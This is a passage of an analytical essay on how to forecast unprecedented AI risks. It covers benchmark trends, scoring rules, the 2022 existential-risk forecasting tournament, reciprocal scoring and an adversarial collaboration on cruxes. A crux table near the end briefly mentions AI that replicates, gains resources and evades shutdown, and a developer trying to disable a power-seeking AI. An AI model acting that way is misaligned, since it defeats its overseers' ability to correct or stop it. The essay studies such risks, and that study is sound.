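# Forecasting unprecedented events in AI risk assessment: experts, superforecasters, markets and analogy

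## What structural models can forecast, and the methods used where they cannot

Forecasting in AI risk assessment means estimating the probability or date of harms and turning points that AI might bring, such as an epidemic that someone starts with a chatbot's help or a sudden jump in what models can do. Regulators have begun to expect such estimates. Developers who sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to estimate "systemic" risks with state-of-the-art methods, and California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to assess risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The rules largely leave the method open, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found no consensus on what the state of the art is.

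*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on forecasting with language models, distinguishes statistical from judgmental forecasting. Statistical forecasting turns tables of data or simulations into a mathematical model. In judgmental forecasting, someone reads news and reports and draws on experience to arrive at a number, with no formula that fixes the answer. Structural models, which are statistical, compute a forecast from measured quantities and an assumed relation between them, so two people with the same data and assumptions get the same answer.

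### What a structural model needs

A structural model needs a measured quantity, a relation that will hold over the forecast period, and past data to estimate that relation. Nuclear engineers had a fair amount of this when the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its Reactor Safety Study in 1975. They used fault trees, in which the analyst starts from a disaster such as damage to the reactor core, works backwards through the combinations of failed parts and human errors that could cause it, gives each a probability, and combines these into a probability for the disaster. This works because designers can list most of the ways a reactor fails, and pumps and valves have failure records.

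Benchmark trends are the most predictable case in AI. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155.1 in December 2025, a gain of 18.4 points in 455 days. A straight line through those two scores, extended by 180 days, predicts a best score of 162.4 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 that day, and it scored 162.5. The match is this close partly by luck, since Epoch's 90% interval for the model runs from about 159 to 166, but a steady gain of 14 points a year fits the whole series of thirteen record-setting models between September 2024 and June 2026. The forecast assumed only that whatever drove the improvement would continue at the same pace for six more months, so it did not require an explanation of why models improve.

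The year of the first AI-enabled mass-casualty attack is hard to forecast by extrapolation or with a fault tree. The yearly count so far is zero, so there is no trend to extrapolate. A fault tree requires estimates of how many people would try, how likely each is to get through every step, and how much AI helps at each one, but there are no failure records for these factors. Benchmarks can show that a capability exists, but, as Jackson and colleagues stress, they do not measure how likely anyone is to use it or how much harm would follow. Incident data are little better, because it is often hard to tell how much of an attack to credit to the AI and how much to the people. Even after an attack, there could be a dispute about whether it counted as AI-enabled.

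Structural models also fail when a capability arrives without a preceding trend. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems published in November 2024. The best AI model at the time solved 2% of them, and within months OpenAI's o3 solved 25%. Extrapolating from the earlier scores would have predicted almost no improvement.

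Some of these jumps may result from how ability is measured. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the policy institute RAND, cites research in which apparently sudden gains in ability became smooth curves when the researchers scored the probability a model gave to the right answer instead of marking each answer right or wrong. Where that holds, a better measure can make the structural model usable again, but only if the measure exists before the jump and someone knows which ability to track.

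### Why the models fail

The most obvious obstacle is the lack of historical data. About four years have passed since the release of ChatGPT without an AI-enabled mass-casualty attack. Four such years would have a 1 in 16 chance of occurring if the probability of an attack were 50% each year, and would be almost certain if it were 0.1%. The absence of attacks so far therefore rules out almost none of the plausible estimates.

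A long record helps little if the process behind it changes. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks their "time horizon", which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined as how long humans typically take to do tasks that a model completes with 50% success. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months, and METR (2026) refitted the trend with newer estimates and got the same figure, 196 days. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forum post from early 2026, the old trend implied a time horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of that year; its author had guessed 24 hours, to allow for a possible speed-up. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months and time horizons of up to 27 hours for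 the best public models on a new, harder set of tasks.

The gap between 20 and 27 hours proves little on its own. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes METR's data and finds that a systematic error in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation tested, so the change from seven months to 3.6 is much harder to attribute to measurement error.

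One likely cause is that AI now does part of the research that produces better AI. METR examined this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the difference. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. Public scores also suggest faster progress. In Epoch AI's data, Anthropic's best model gained about 13.5 points a year from February 2024 to November 2025, and about 23 a year from then until June 2026. The frontier line stayed straight during this time because other companies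 held the record for nearly all of it and Anthropic was catching up.

Adversaries are a separate problem because they adapt to what they learn, whereas publishing a valve's failure rate does not make the valve fail more often. An attacker who learns that defenders have secured one route will look for another, and defenders respond in turn, so the success rate an analyst estimates this year may change as both sides adapt. Jackson and colleagues count such feedback among the main reasons why methods built for closed and fairly static systems carry over badly to AI.

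Other outcomes depend on a decision or a new idea. A decision by one company's board or an order from one government may determine whether a dangerous model reaches the public in March or never. The timing of new ideas is just as hard to predict. Models that reason at length before they answer came out in September 2024. Epoch AI puts progress among models without that ability at 6 points a year, compared with 14 points a year since then. Someone who started from the best score of June 2024 and added 6 points a year would have expected about 142 two years later, some 20 points too low. The older scores did not show when progress would speed up. Forecasts can also influence decisions, as Sarma and colleagues point out. Moore's Law began as an observation about computer chips, but chipmakers came to feel they had to keep to it, which made it more accurate. A prominent warning about an AI-enabled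 attack might instead prompt defences that prevent the attack, which would make the warning look mistaken.

All of these problems apply to the attack question, so people who want a numerical estimate turn to judgment. They use four main methods.

### Four ways to get a number from judgment

Expert elicitation asks people who know the subject, such as virologists, AI researchers or security analysts, to estimate how likely an event is. A facilitator leads them through a set procedure, sometimes the Delphi method, in which they answer separately, see the group's anonymous answers and reasons, and revise. The incentive is usually weak, either a modest fee or professional interest. The method assumes that people who know how something works are also good at judging how likely it is, and past surveys give some reason to doubt this. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median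 AI researcher expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047, but the median forecast for full automation of labour was 2116. Automation also requires the economy to adopt the machines, but that probably wouldn't take 69 years, and the wording of the question surely explains part of the gap.

Superforecaster panels draw on generalists who have beaten most other entrants in forecasting tournaments, mainly on geopolitical questions that resolve within about a year. Organisers score their answers and often pay prizes, which gives the forecasters a reason to be accurate when the answer arrives in time to be scored. The forecasters may know little about viruses or neural networks. Relying on them means assuming that careful habits of estimation make up for that, and that these habits work as well for questions about 2100 as for questions about next spring. Recruitment can also bias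 a panel. In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, said that three superforecasters turned down his 2022 tournament because they thought the risks too small to be worth their time.

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts whose prices imply probabilities. If a contract pays $1 should an event happen and it trades at 12 cents, the implied probability is roughly 12%. Traders with better information can profit by correcting the price, which gives markets the most direct incentive for accuracy of the four methods. This requires informed people with enough money and patience to trade. Few want to lock up capital for decades, and the prices of long-dated or thinly traded contracts can differ greatly from the probabilities anyone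 believes. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus avoid the need for capital by pooling and scoring stated probabilities without any trading.

To forecast by analogy, an analyst picks a reference class of past cases, counts how often the event happened in it, and uses that base rate as the forecast. Analysts are not paid or scored on their choice of cases, so only the prospect of criticism constrains it, and that choice can determine the forecast. Electrification took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing, as Sarma and colleagues recount, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. Both are reasonable precedents for how fast AI will spread. The analyst has to assume that the old cases resemble the new one in the respects that matter, which is often what people disagree about.

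Researchers now put the same questions to language models too, alone or in place of human panel members.

### Scoring a forecast and pooling several

Once an event has happened or failed to happen, a scoring rule turns a probability into a grade. Write p for the stated probability, and let o be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The two common rules are:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Logarithmic score = ln p if the event happens, ln(1 − p) if it does not

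A lower Brier score is better, and zero is perfect. Logarithmic scores are zero or negative, and closer to zero is better. Here is how two forecasters fare on a single question:

| Stated probability | Brier, event happens | Brier, it does not | Log, event happens | Log, it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | −0.51 | −0.92 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.11 | −2.30 |

Under both rules, forecasters get the best expected score by announcing what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is q but announces p. Their expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The forecaster controls only the last term, which is zero when p equals q. If the forecaster believes the chance is 70%, announcing 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while announcing 100% gives a worse score of 0.30.

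The Brier and logarithmic scoring rules differ most for probabilities near 0% or 100%. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it one chance in a thousand and another gave it one in a million, their Brier scores are nearly equal, at 0.998 and 0.999998, but their logarithmic scores are −6.9 and −13.8. The logarithmic rule is therefore more informative for catastrophes, although it gives a score of minus infinity to a forecaster who says 0% and turns out to be wrong.

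A panel's forecasts have to be combined into a single number. If five forecasters put a risk at 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.5%, 1% and 25%, the mean is 5.4% and the median is 0.5%. The highest forecast accounts for more than nine-tenths of the mean, but the median would be the same if that forecast were 2%. The mean is the right choice for a reader who thinks each forecaster is equally likely to be right, because a one-in-five chance that the risk is 25% is by itself a 5% risk. The median protects better against careless answers and misread questions. The two tend to be close for middling probabilities but can differ tenfold for small ones, so readers need to know which one is being used to interpret a headline figure for a catastrophic risk.

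### Why rare events give almost no feedback

Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.3% and another puts it at 1.5%. The second estimate is five times the first, and a government that believed it would spend very differently. If a year passes without a catastrophe, the first forecaster had given that outcome a probability of 0.997 and the second had given it 0.985, so the evidence favours the lower estimate by 0.997/0.985, or about 1.012 to 1. Someone who began the year thinking the two estimates equally likely to be right would now give the lower one a probability of only about 50.3%.

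If the two forecasts, 0.3% and 1.5% a year, start at even odds, each year without the event multiplies the odds in favour of 0.3% by 0.997/0.985, or about 1.012. Reaching odds of 10 to 1 takes ln 10 divided by ln(0.997/0.985), which is 2.303/0.0121, or about 190 years without the event. Even if 0.3% is correct, there is a 43% chance that the event happens at least once in those 190 years. One occurrence would favour the 1.5% forecast by 5 to 1, and it would take another 133 years without the event to cancel that out.

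Brier scores are just as uninformative for rare events. Forecasting 1.5% when the true probability is 0.3% worsens the expected score by 0.000144 per question. Forecasting 60% when the true probability is 30% worsens it by 0.09, 625 times as much. In that second case, the results of about a dozen independent questions, which a tournament can ask in an afternoon, will on average favor a forecaster who says 30% over one who always says 60% by 10 to 1.

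Without feedback, people's estimates of small probabilities can vary widely. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris about a survey in which members of the public put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 2%. His team then showed the same people the known probabilities of some rare events and asked again. The median answer fell 600,000-fold, to one in 30 million. The low numbers they had just seen may have influenced the second answer as much as the habit of using "2%" to mean "unlikely" influenced the first. No event short of extinction is likely to show, within the respondents' lifetimes, which answer was more accurate.

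Anyone comparing forecasting methods for unprecedented events has to judge them on substitute questions. These might concern the same subject over a shorter period (such as next year's benchmark scores), events common enough to count, or the result of an upcoming experiment. The comparison is valid only if skill on the substitute questions carries over to the real one.

Skill at forecasting short-term questions may carry over to unprecedented events, since checking base rates and changing one's mind in proportion to the evidence should help on any question. But short-term questions also reward expecting things to stay roughly as they are, because within a year they usually do, and that habit would hurt forecasts of a break with the past. Sarma and colleagues warn that good calibration on short-term, well-defined questions does not guarantee good calibration on long-term, vague ones, and they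 see no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give subject knowledge relative to forecasting skill. Karger adds that the truth may lie outside the range of both experts' and superforecasters' forecasts, in which case averaging the two groups' forecasts is no safer than choosing one group's.

Even if skill does carry over, scoring forecasts for the next two years cannot show which forecasters to believe about the rest of the century if they agree about those two years. In the 2022 tournament, Karger's team compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried. They looked for near-term questions on which the two groups gave clearly different answers and found hardly any.

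## The 2022 tournament on existential risks and how its forecasts turned out

Karger's team searched for those near-term disagreements in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before ChatGPT came out. In it, 169 people forecast and argued about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade one another, and whether accuracy on short-run questions correlates with any particular view of long-run risk.

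### The participants and their incentives

The full report on the tournament lists 80 experts: 32 on AI, 12 each on biological and nuclear risks, 9 on climate and 15 on long-run risks in general. The other 89 participants were superforecasters. (Some of the institute's own summaries swap the two totals, but the breakdown by field adds up to 80.)

Neither group was a random sample. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruists, whose movement has long ranked AI among the greatest threats to humanity. But Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the most worried experts may have stayed away because they would rather spend 50 hours reducing a risk than estimating it.

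Each forecaster first gave probabilities without seeing anyone else's. They then revised their forecasts in teams made up of only experts or only superforecasters. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. In the final stage, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Everyone answered the questions about extinction and catastrophe, plus a random subset of shorter-run questions on topics such as AI benchmarks. They also had to explain their forecasts, and wrote more than five million words in total.

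For the short-run questions, the institute put money in escrow and promised bonuses in 2024 and 2030 under a proper scoring rule, which, like the Brier score, rewards honest answers. To encourage persuasion, it also paid cash prizes for the comments and explanations that teammates voted most useful. Accuracy bonuses would not work for questions about 2100, because few people will work harder for a bonus that arrives in 78 years, and no one would be alive to collect a bonus for correctly predicting extinction. The prizes for explanations could cover those questions because teammates voted during the tournament.

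### Paying for forecasts that nobody can check

The organisers used reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommended for this kind of question in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) describe the method in *Reciprocal Scoring*. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong records, splits them into groups that cannot communicate, and pays each forecaster according to how close they come to the other group's median forecast. If a forecaster expects the other group to research the question honestly, their best guess at that group's median is their own honest forecast.

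Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. Each would estimate 0 with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, and 500 million after serious modelling. All three could write 0 and win, and none of them would gain by changing their answer alone. They would avoid this outcome only if Bob and Charlie knew that someone like Anna always does the work, and expected careful work to lead everyone to the same answer.

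The paper also gives a mathematical version. Let θ be the true value, f a forecaster's answer and f̄ the average answer of the others. The forecaster gets a noisy signal of θ, which becomes more precise with effort e, and wants to maximise

U = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e)

Here α measures how much the forecaster cares about the truth for its own sake, π is the size of the prize for matching the others, and C(e) is the cost of the effort. The best answer is a weighted average of two expectations:

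f = (α·E[θ] + π·E[f̄]) / (α + π)

If everyone's signals are right on average, both expectations equal the forecaster's own signal, so the forecaster does best by reporting it honestly. A larger prize then makes effort more worthwhile, which is the method's appeal.

If a forecaster believes that the others' answers will be too high by an amount b, the same formula gives the forecaster's own estimate plus b·π/(α + π). A forecaster to whom the prize matters nine times as much as the truth will therefore adopt 90% of the error they expect from the others. A larger prize thus increases conformity as well as effort. If nobody notices the error, everyone gives the same wrong answer and the organiser pays the full prize for it.

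Karger and colleagues use track records to justify assuming that b is small. Superforecasters have proved well calibrated on a broad range of questions, so a forecaster has little reason to expect a biased panel. This reasoning works for elections and oil prices, but applying it to human extinction assumes that their calibration carries over to such questions, which is the point in dispute.

They also discuss private information and collusion. A forecaster who finds an important article in an obscure language has a reason to ignore it, since the other team may not have seen it. Large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Friends on opposing teams could agree to submit the same number, so the organiser should keep membership anonymous or score people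 against several teams.

Their main evidence for the method comes from questions that did resolve. In June 2021 they recruited 1,284 people online to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group competed for $100 prizes for accuracy. A second group, under reciprocal scoring, competed for $100 prizes for coming closest to a panel of superforecasters. A control group knew that a random draw would decide its prizes. On a standardised measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 with payment for accuracy, −0.52 with reciprocal scoring and −0.34 in the control group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than payment for accuracy (−0.51 against −0.61).

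Rewarding people for predicting a good panel's answer thus motivates them about as well as rewarding them for predicting the truth, at least over a few weeks. But the method worked because the panel was good. The 17 superforecasters had a median error of −0.87, the best of any group. No comparable evidence exists for any panel on extinction. In a second study, two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how various policies would affect American COVID-19 deaths, and their answers converged. Karger and colleagues think the resulting ranking of policies holds up in hindsight. The convergence itself is weak evidence of accuracy because the method rewards forecasters for agreeing.

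Forecasters in the XPT gave their own probability for each long-run risk and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would answer. They could earn reciprocal-scoring bonuses only for their predictions about other people. The XPT's headline medians come from the forecasters' own probabilities, so the incentive to conform did not directly distort them, but forecasters also had no direct incentive to make them accurate.

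According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), the participants who best predicted other people's views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This is weak evidence that the lower probabilities are more accurate, because superforecasters were better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters' views. The two groups predicted experts' views about equally well. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with each other, which gave them an advantage unrelated to knowing how dangerous AI is.

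### What the two groups predicted

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Its extinction questions also covered a fall in the population to below 5,000. These were the median probabilities at the end of the tournament:

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
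| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from natural causes | 0.004% | 0.004% |

The experts' median probability for an AI catastrophe was six times the superforecasters', and for extinction caused by AI it was eight times. The two groups agreed almost perfectly on natural causes, such as asteroid impacts, which is informative because forecasters can calculate a base rate for these from the geological record. Karger pointed out to Rodriguez and Harris that this agreement is evidence against one simple explanation of the gap, that experts exaggerate every small probability.

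Participants who gave higher probabilities for AI risks also tended to give higher ones for the other man-made risks, biological and nuclear, so part of the disagreement is probably about how fragile civilisation is rather than about AI in particular.

Using 3% rather than 0.38% can change the answer to a policy question. Rodriguez mentioned Matt Clancy's analysis of whether faster science is good for the world, where the results depended heavily on which group's forecasts he used. Karger advises running such analyses with both numbers and treating the conclusion as uncertain if it changes.

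### Four months of argument

In their private first-stage forecasts, the AI experts put extinction caused by AI at 6% and the superforecasters put it at 0.5%. By the end of the tournament, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the ratio fell only from 12 to 8. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially moved the other.

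Even the experts' drop from 6% to 3% may have had little to do with persuasion. Karger suggested that news about growing attention to AI safety could have reassured them. Dropout could also have lowered their median without anyone changing their mind, if the more worried experts left first. Before the end, 51% of the experts had left, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

The quality of the debate varied. Karger recalled experts citing the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates and superforecasters replying that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence. Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement described teams of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and waits of more than a week for a reply. One participant had spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics. Months of online comments in the XPT did not bring the groups together, but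 a better format might have. The institute later tried a format with fewer people and much closer engagement.

### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises the results. Four of the AI questions concerned MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects), QuALITY (reading comprehension on long texts) and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a standard that AI systems reached in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened, with the logarithmic score it would earn on a yes-or-no question:

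| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Log score, experts | Log score, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | −1.54 | −2.38 |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | −1.39 | −2.63 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | −0.83 | −1.60 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | −2.45 | −3.77 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | −1.55 | −2.60 |

Both groups did badly. Someone who knew nothing and answered 50% every time would have scored −0.69.

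On the Olympiad question, the experts score ln 0.086 = −2.45 and the superforecasters ln 0.023 = −3.77. The difference of 1.32 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 0.086/0.023, or 3.7 to 1, in favour of the experts' forecast. If no AI system had reached gold, the experts would have scored −0.09 and the superforecasters −0.02. The superforecasters' lower forecast would therefore have gained them 0.07 without a gold medal but lost them 1.32 with one, so it gave a better expected score than the experts' forecast only if the true chance of gold was below about 5%.

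By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

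Experts in both fields expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Optimism about the technology in one's own field would produce this pattern, so the AI experts may not have done better because they understood AI.

Across all 38 questions, the most accurate group of participants scored only 0.18 standard deviations better than the least accurate, about the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference was not statistically significant. Both groups were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

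### Pooling and two simple rules

Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, enough to move an average forecaster to about the 84th percentile. Choosing the more accurate group would have helped much less. Pooling works because one person's overestimate offsets another's underestimate, so it cannot remove an error that nearly everyone shares. On the four AI questions, the midpoint between the two groups' forecasts would have given an average probability of about 17%, which is less accurate than the experts' own.

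The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the participants' forecasts with two rules that require no judgment, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. There was weak evidence that the pooled forecasts beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule.

This is a weak result for four months of work, though the mix of questions favoured the rules. Many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule would have missed the Olympiad gold. It also gives extinction a probability of zero, and that forecast will look correct as long as anyone is alive to check it. The XPT is good evidence that forecasters of slow-moving quantities with a record should start from the trend and need a strong reason to depart from it, but it gives no such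 guidance for events that have no trend.

### Whether short-run accuracy shows whom to believe about 2100

The institute compared forecasters' short-run accuracy with their estimates of the various risks by 2100 and found that all the correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant. The organisers had hoped that the accurate forecasters would share a view of the long-run risks, but they did not. The year before, Karger had told Rodriguez and Harris that he expected the results to be "muddled", perhaps with the experts ahead on AI.

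This may mean that neither group has earned extra trust on extinction, or that 38 questions are too few, and too closely related, to reveal a link that exists. *The forecasting proficiency test*, an essay by a participant in the project that first identified superforecasters, estimates that it takes around 100 questions to tell consistent accuracy from lucky guesses.

A rough calculation shows how much luck matters here. Suppose that with 100 independent questions, skill accounts for 80% of the variation in people's scores and luck for the rest. With n questions, skill's share is then n/(n + 25), which is 60% for 38 questions. Luck reduces the correlation we would expect to observe to the true correlation multiplied by the square root of that share, so a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and views on extinction would appear as about 0.23. With 110 to 170 participants, chance alone will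 usually produce correlations no larger than 0.15 to 0.19. The XPT would therefore probably have detected a true correlation of 0.3, but one of 0.1 would have appeared as about 0.08, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

But the questions were not independent, since anyone who expected rapid AI progress did well on several at once. If luck on any two questions has a correlation of just 0.1, then 38 questions carry as much information as 38/(1 + 37 × 0.1), or about eight, independent ones. The true correlation of 0.3 would then appear as about 0.15, which is too small for the tournament to detect reliably. Many participants also answered only some of the questions, which makes the correlation even harder to detect.

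So the data are evidence against a strong link between short-run accuracy and views on extinction, but there could be a moderate one. This supports the second reading as a criticism of the test, but it isn't a reason to trust either group more today, because a link too weak to detect could favour either side.

The AI questions alone are more favourable to the experts. Multiplying the ratios for the four outcomes gives odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of their forecasts over the superforecasters'. The true odds are much lower because all four outcomes reflect the same surge in language models' ability. If the outcomes count as a single independent test, the odds are nearer 3 to 1.

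That is some reason to prefer the experts' views on how fast AI will improve, but extinction also depends on what powerful AI would do and whether people could stop it. A survey after the tournament helps to separate these questions. The superforecasters who responded gave a 0.225% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. When asked to assume that artificial general intelligence, AI that can fully substitute for human labour, arrives by 2070, they gave a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100. The AI experts who responded, fewer than 25 of them, gave 2% and 6% on the same two questions. Superforecasters who accepted that they had been wrong about the pace of AI would therefore have grounds to raise their estimate several-fold, but it would still be well below the experts' estimate. Most of the remaining disagreement is about what happens after such systems exist, and benchmark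 results provide no evidence about that.

More questions of the same kind may not help much either. Karger compared the problem to telling a flat line from the start of an exponential curve while the two still look alike.

The next batch of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on the risks of superintelligent AI, will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. The result will favour the experts by 9 to 1 if he does, and the superforecasters by 0.99/0.91, or about 1.09 to 1, if he does not.

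## An attempt to find the evidence that would settle the disagreement

By the end of the tournament, AI experts put the probability of extinction caused by AI at 3%, superforecasters put it at 0.38%, and there was no agreed explanation for the gap. The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a much smaller group. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) calls the project an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify what evidence would change their minds.

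Eleven of the 22 participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had all put the risk below 1% in the XPT. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists whom the institute expected to put it above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, recommended many of them. The institute chose people because they disagreed, so the gap between the groups does not show how opinion is distributed among experts.

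They forecast whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. That meant human extinction or a collapse that keeps either the population below 1 million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

### Eight weeks of closer argument

Some readers of the XPT results had blamed the lack of convergence on shallow debate. This time the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with an opponent and had to summarise that person's views. Even so, the sceptics' median forecast rose only from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them credited how governments and the public reacted to AI that spring, not anything a sceptic had told them.

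At the end, each group's list of the other side's best arguments closely matched the other side's own list. People can summarise an argument without grasping how strong it is, but simple misunderstanding is now an unlikely explanation for the disagreement.

Scholars in other fields report that their beliefs changed more. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of those who had taken part in adversarial collaborations said their beliefs had changed, 24% said they had not, and 41% gave a complicated answer. But these scholars could run new studies together, while the forecasters had only arguments and two months of news.

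### How to score a crux

Organisers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all resolving by 2030, and turned the best into forecasting questions. Call the crux C and the catastrophe U. Each participant gave the probability of C and their estimate of U if C happens. The researchers then worked out the estimate of U if C does not happen, because today's estimate has to be the weighted average of the two:

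P(U) = P(C)·P(U|C) + P(not C)·P(U|not C)

The value of information measures how much someone expects the answer to change their belief:

VOI = P(C)·D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C)·D(P(U|not C), P(U))

D(p, q) = p·log₁₀(p/q) + (1 − p)·log₁₀((1 − p)/(1 − q))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Here it is the expected gain in logarithmic score from forecasting p instead of q when p is the right probability.

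Take "Riley", a concerned participant who put the risk at 30%. One crux was whether at least three of five named researchers in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) would say by 2030 that their own estimate of the risk had halved. Riley gave this a 20% chance and would then drop to 15%. For the average to stay at 30%, Riley must rise to 33.75% if it does not happen. The two divergences are 0.0265 and 0.0014, so

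VOI = 0.2 × 0.0265 + 0.8 × 0.0014 = 0.0064

Resolving this crux would change Riley's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe by an average of 6 percentage points. The most valuable thing Riley could learn is whether AI will cause a catastrophe, which would have a value of 0.265, and resolving this crux would provide 2.4% of that.

The averaging rule also means that a sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% cannot consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of later holding an estimate above 1%. One sceptic thought there was about a 50% chance that they would change their forecast within seven years, almost certainly upwards. They concluded that it was already too low and multiplied it by ten.

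This table gives the group medians for some of the cruxes Rosenberg and colleagues tested. Each median may come from a different person's forecast, so the rows do not exactly satisfy the averaging rule.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Risk if yes | Risk if no | Sceptics: chance of event | Risk if yes | Risk if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find AI can replicate, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 22.8% | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
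| Alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 6% | 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Superforecasters' median risk reaches 5% | 30% | 28% | 16.7% | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Developer tries to disable a power-seeking AI | 30% | 30% | 17.8% | 5% | 0.2% | 0.12% |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | 10% | 20% | 23.8% | 20% | 0.12% | 0.1% |

The most informative 2030 question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median sceptic gave no weight to the alignment researchers' opinions. These two questions do little to settle the disagreement because they don't identify what evidence would have persuaded the researchers or the superforecasters.

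Some large disagreements turned out to be irrelevant to the risk. The concerned group gave an 80% chance that the US government would require testing of AI systems before deployment, and the sceptics gave 10%, but learning the answer would not have changed the median participant's risk forecast in either group. The concerned group's median probability of explosive economic growth, meaning world output rising more than 15% in a year by 2070, was 43%, and the sceptics' was 2%. But ten participants thought such growth would mean a higher risk of catastrophe, eight thought it would mean a lower risk, and four saw no difference. Some took it as a sign that people could control powerful AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI was near.

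### How much of the gap the best crux would close

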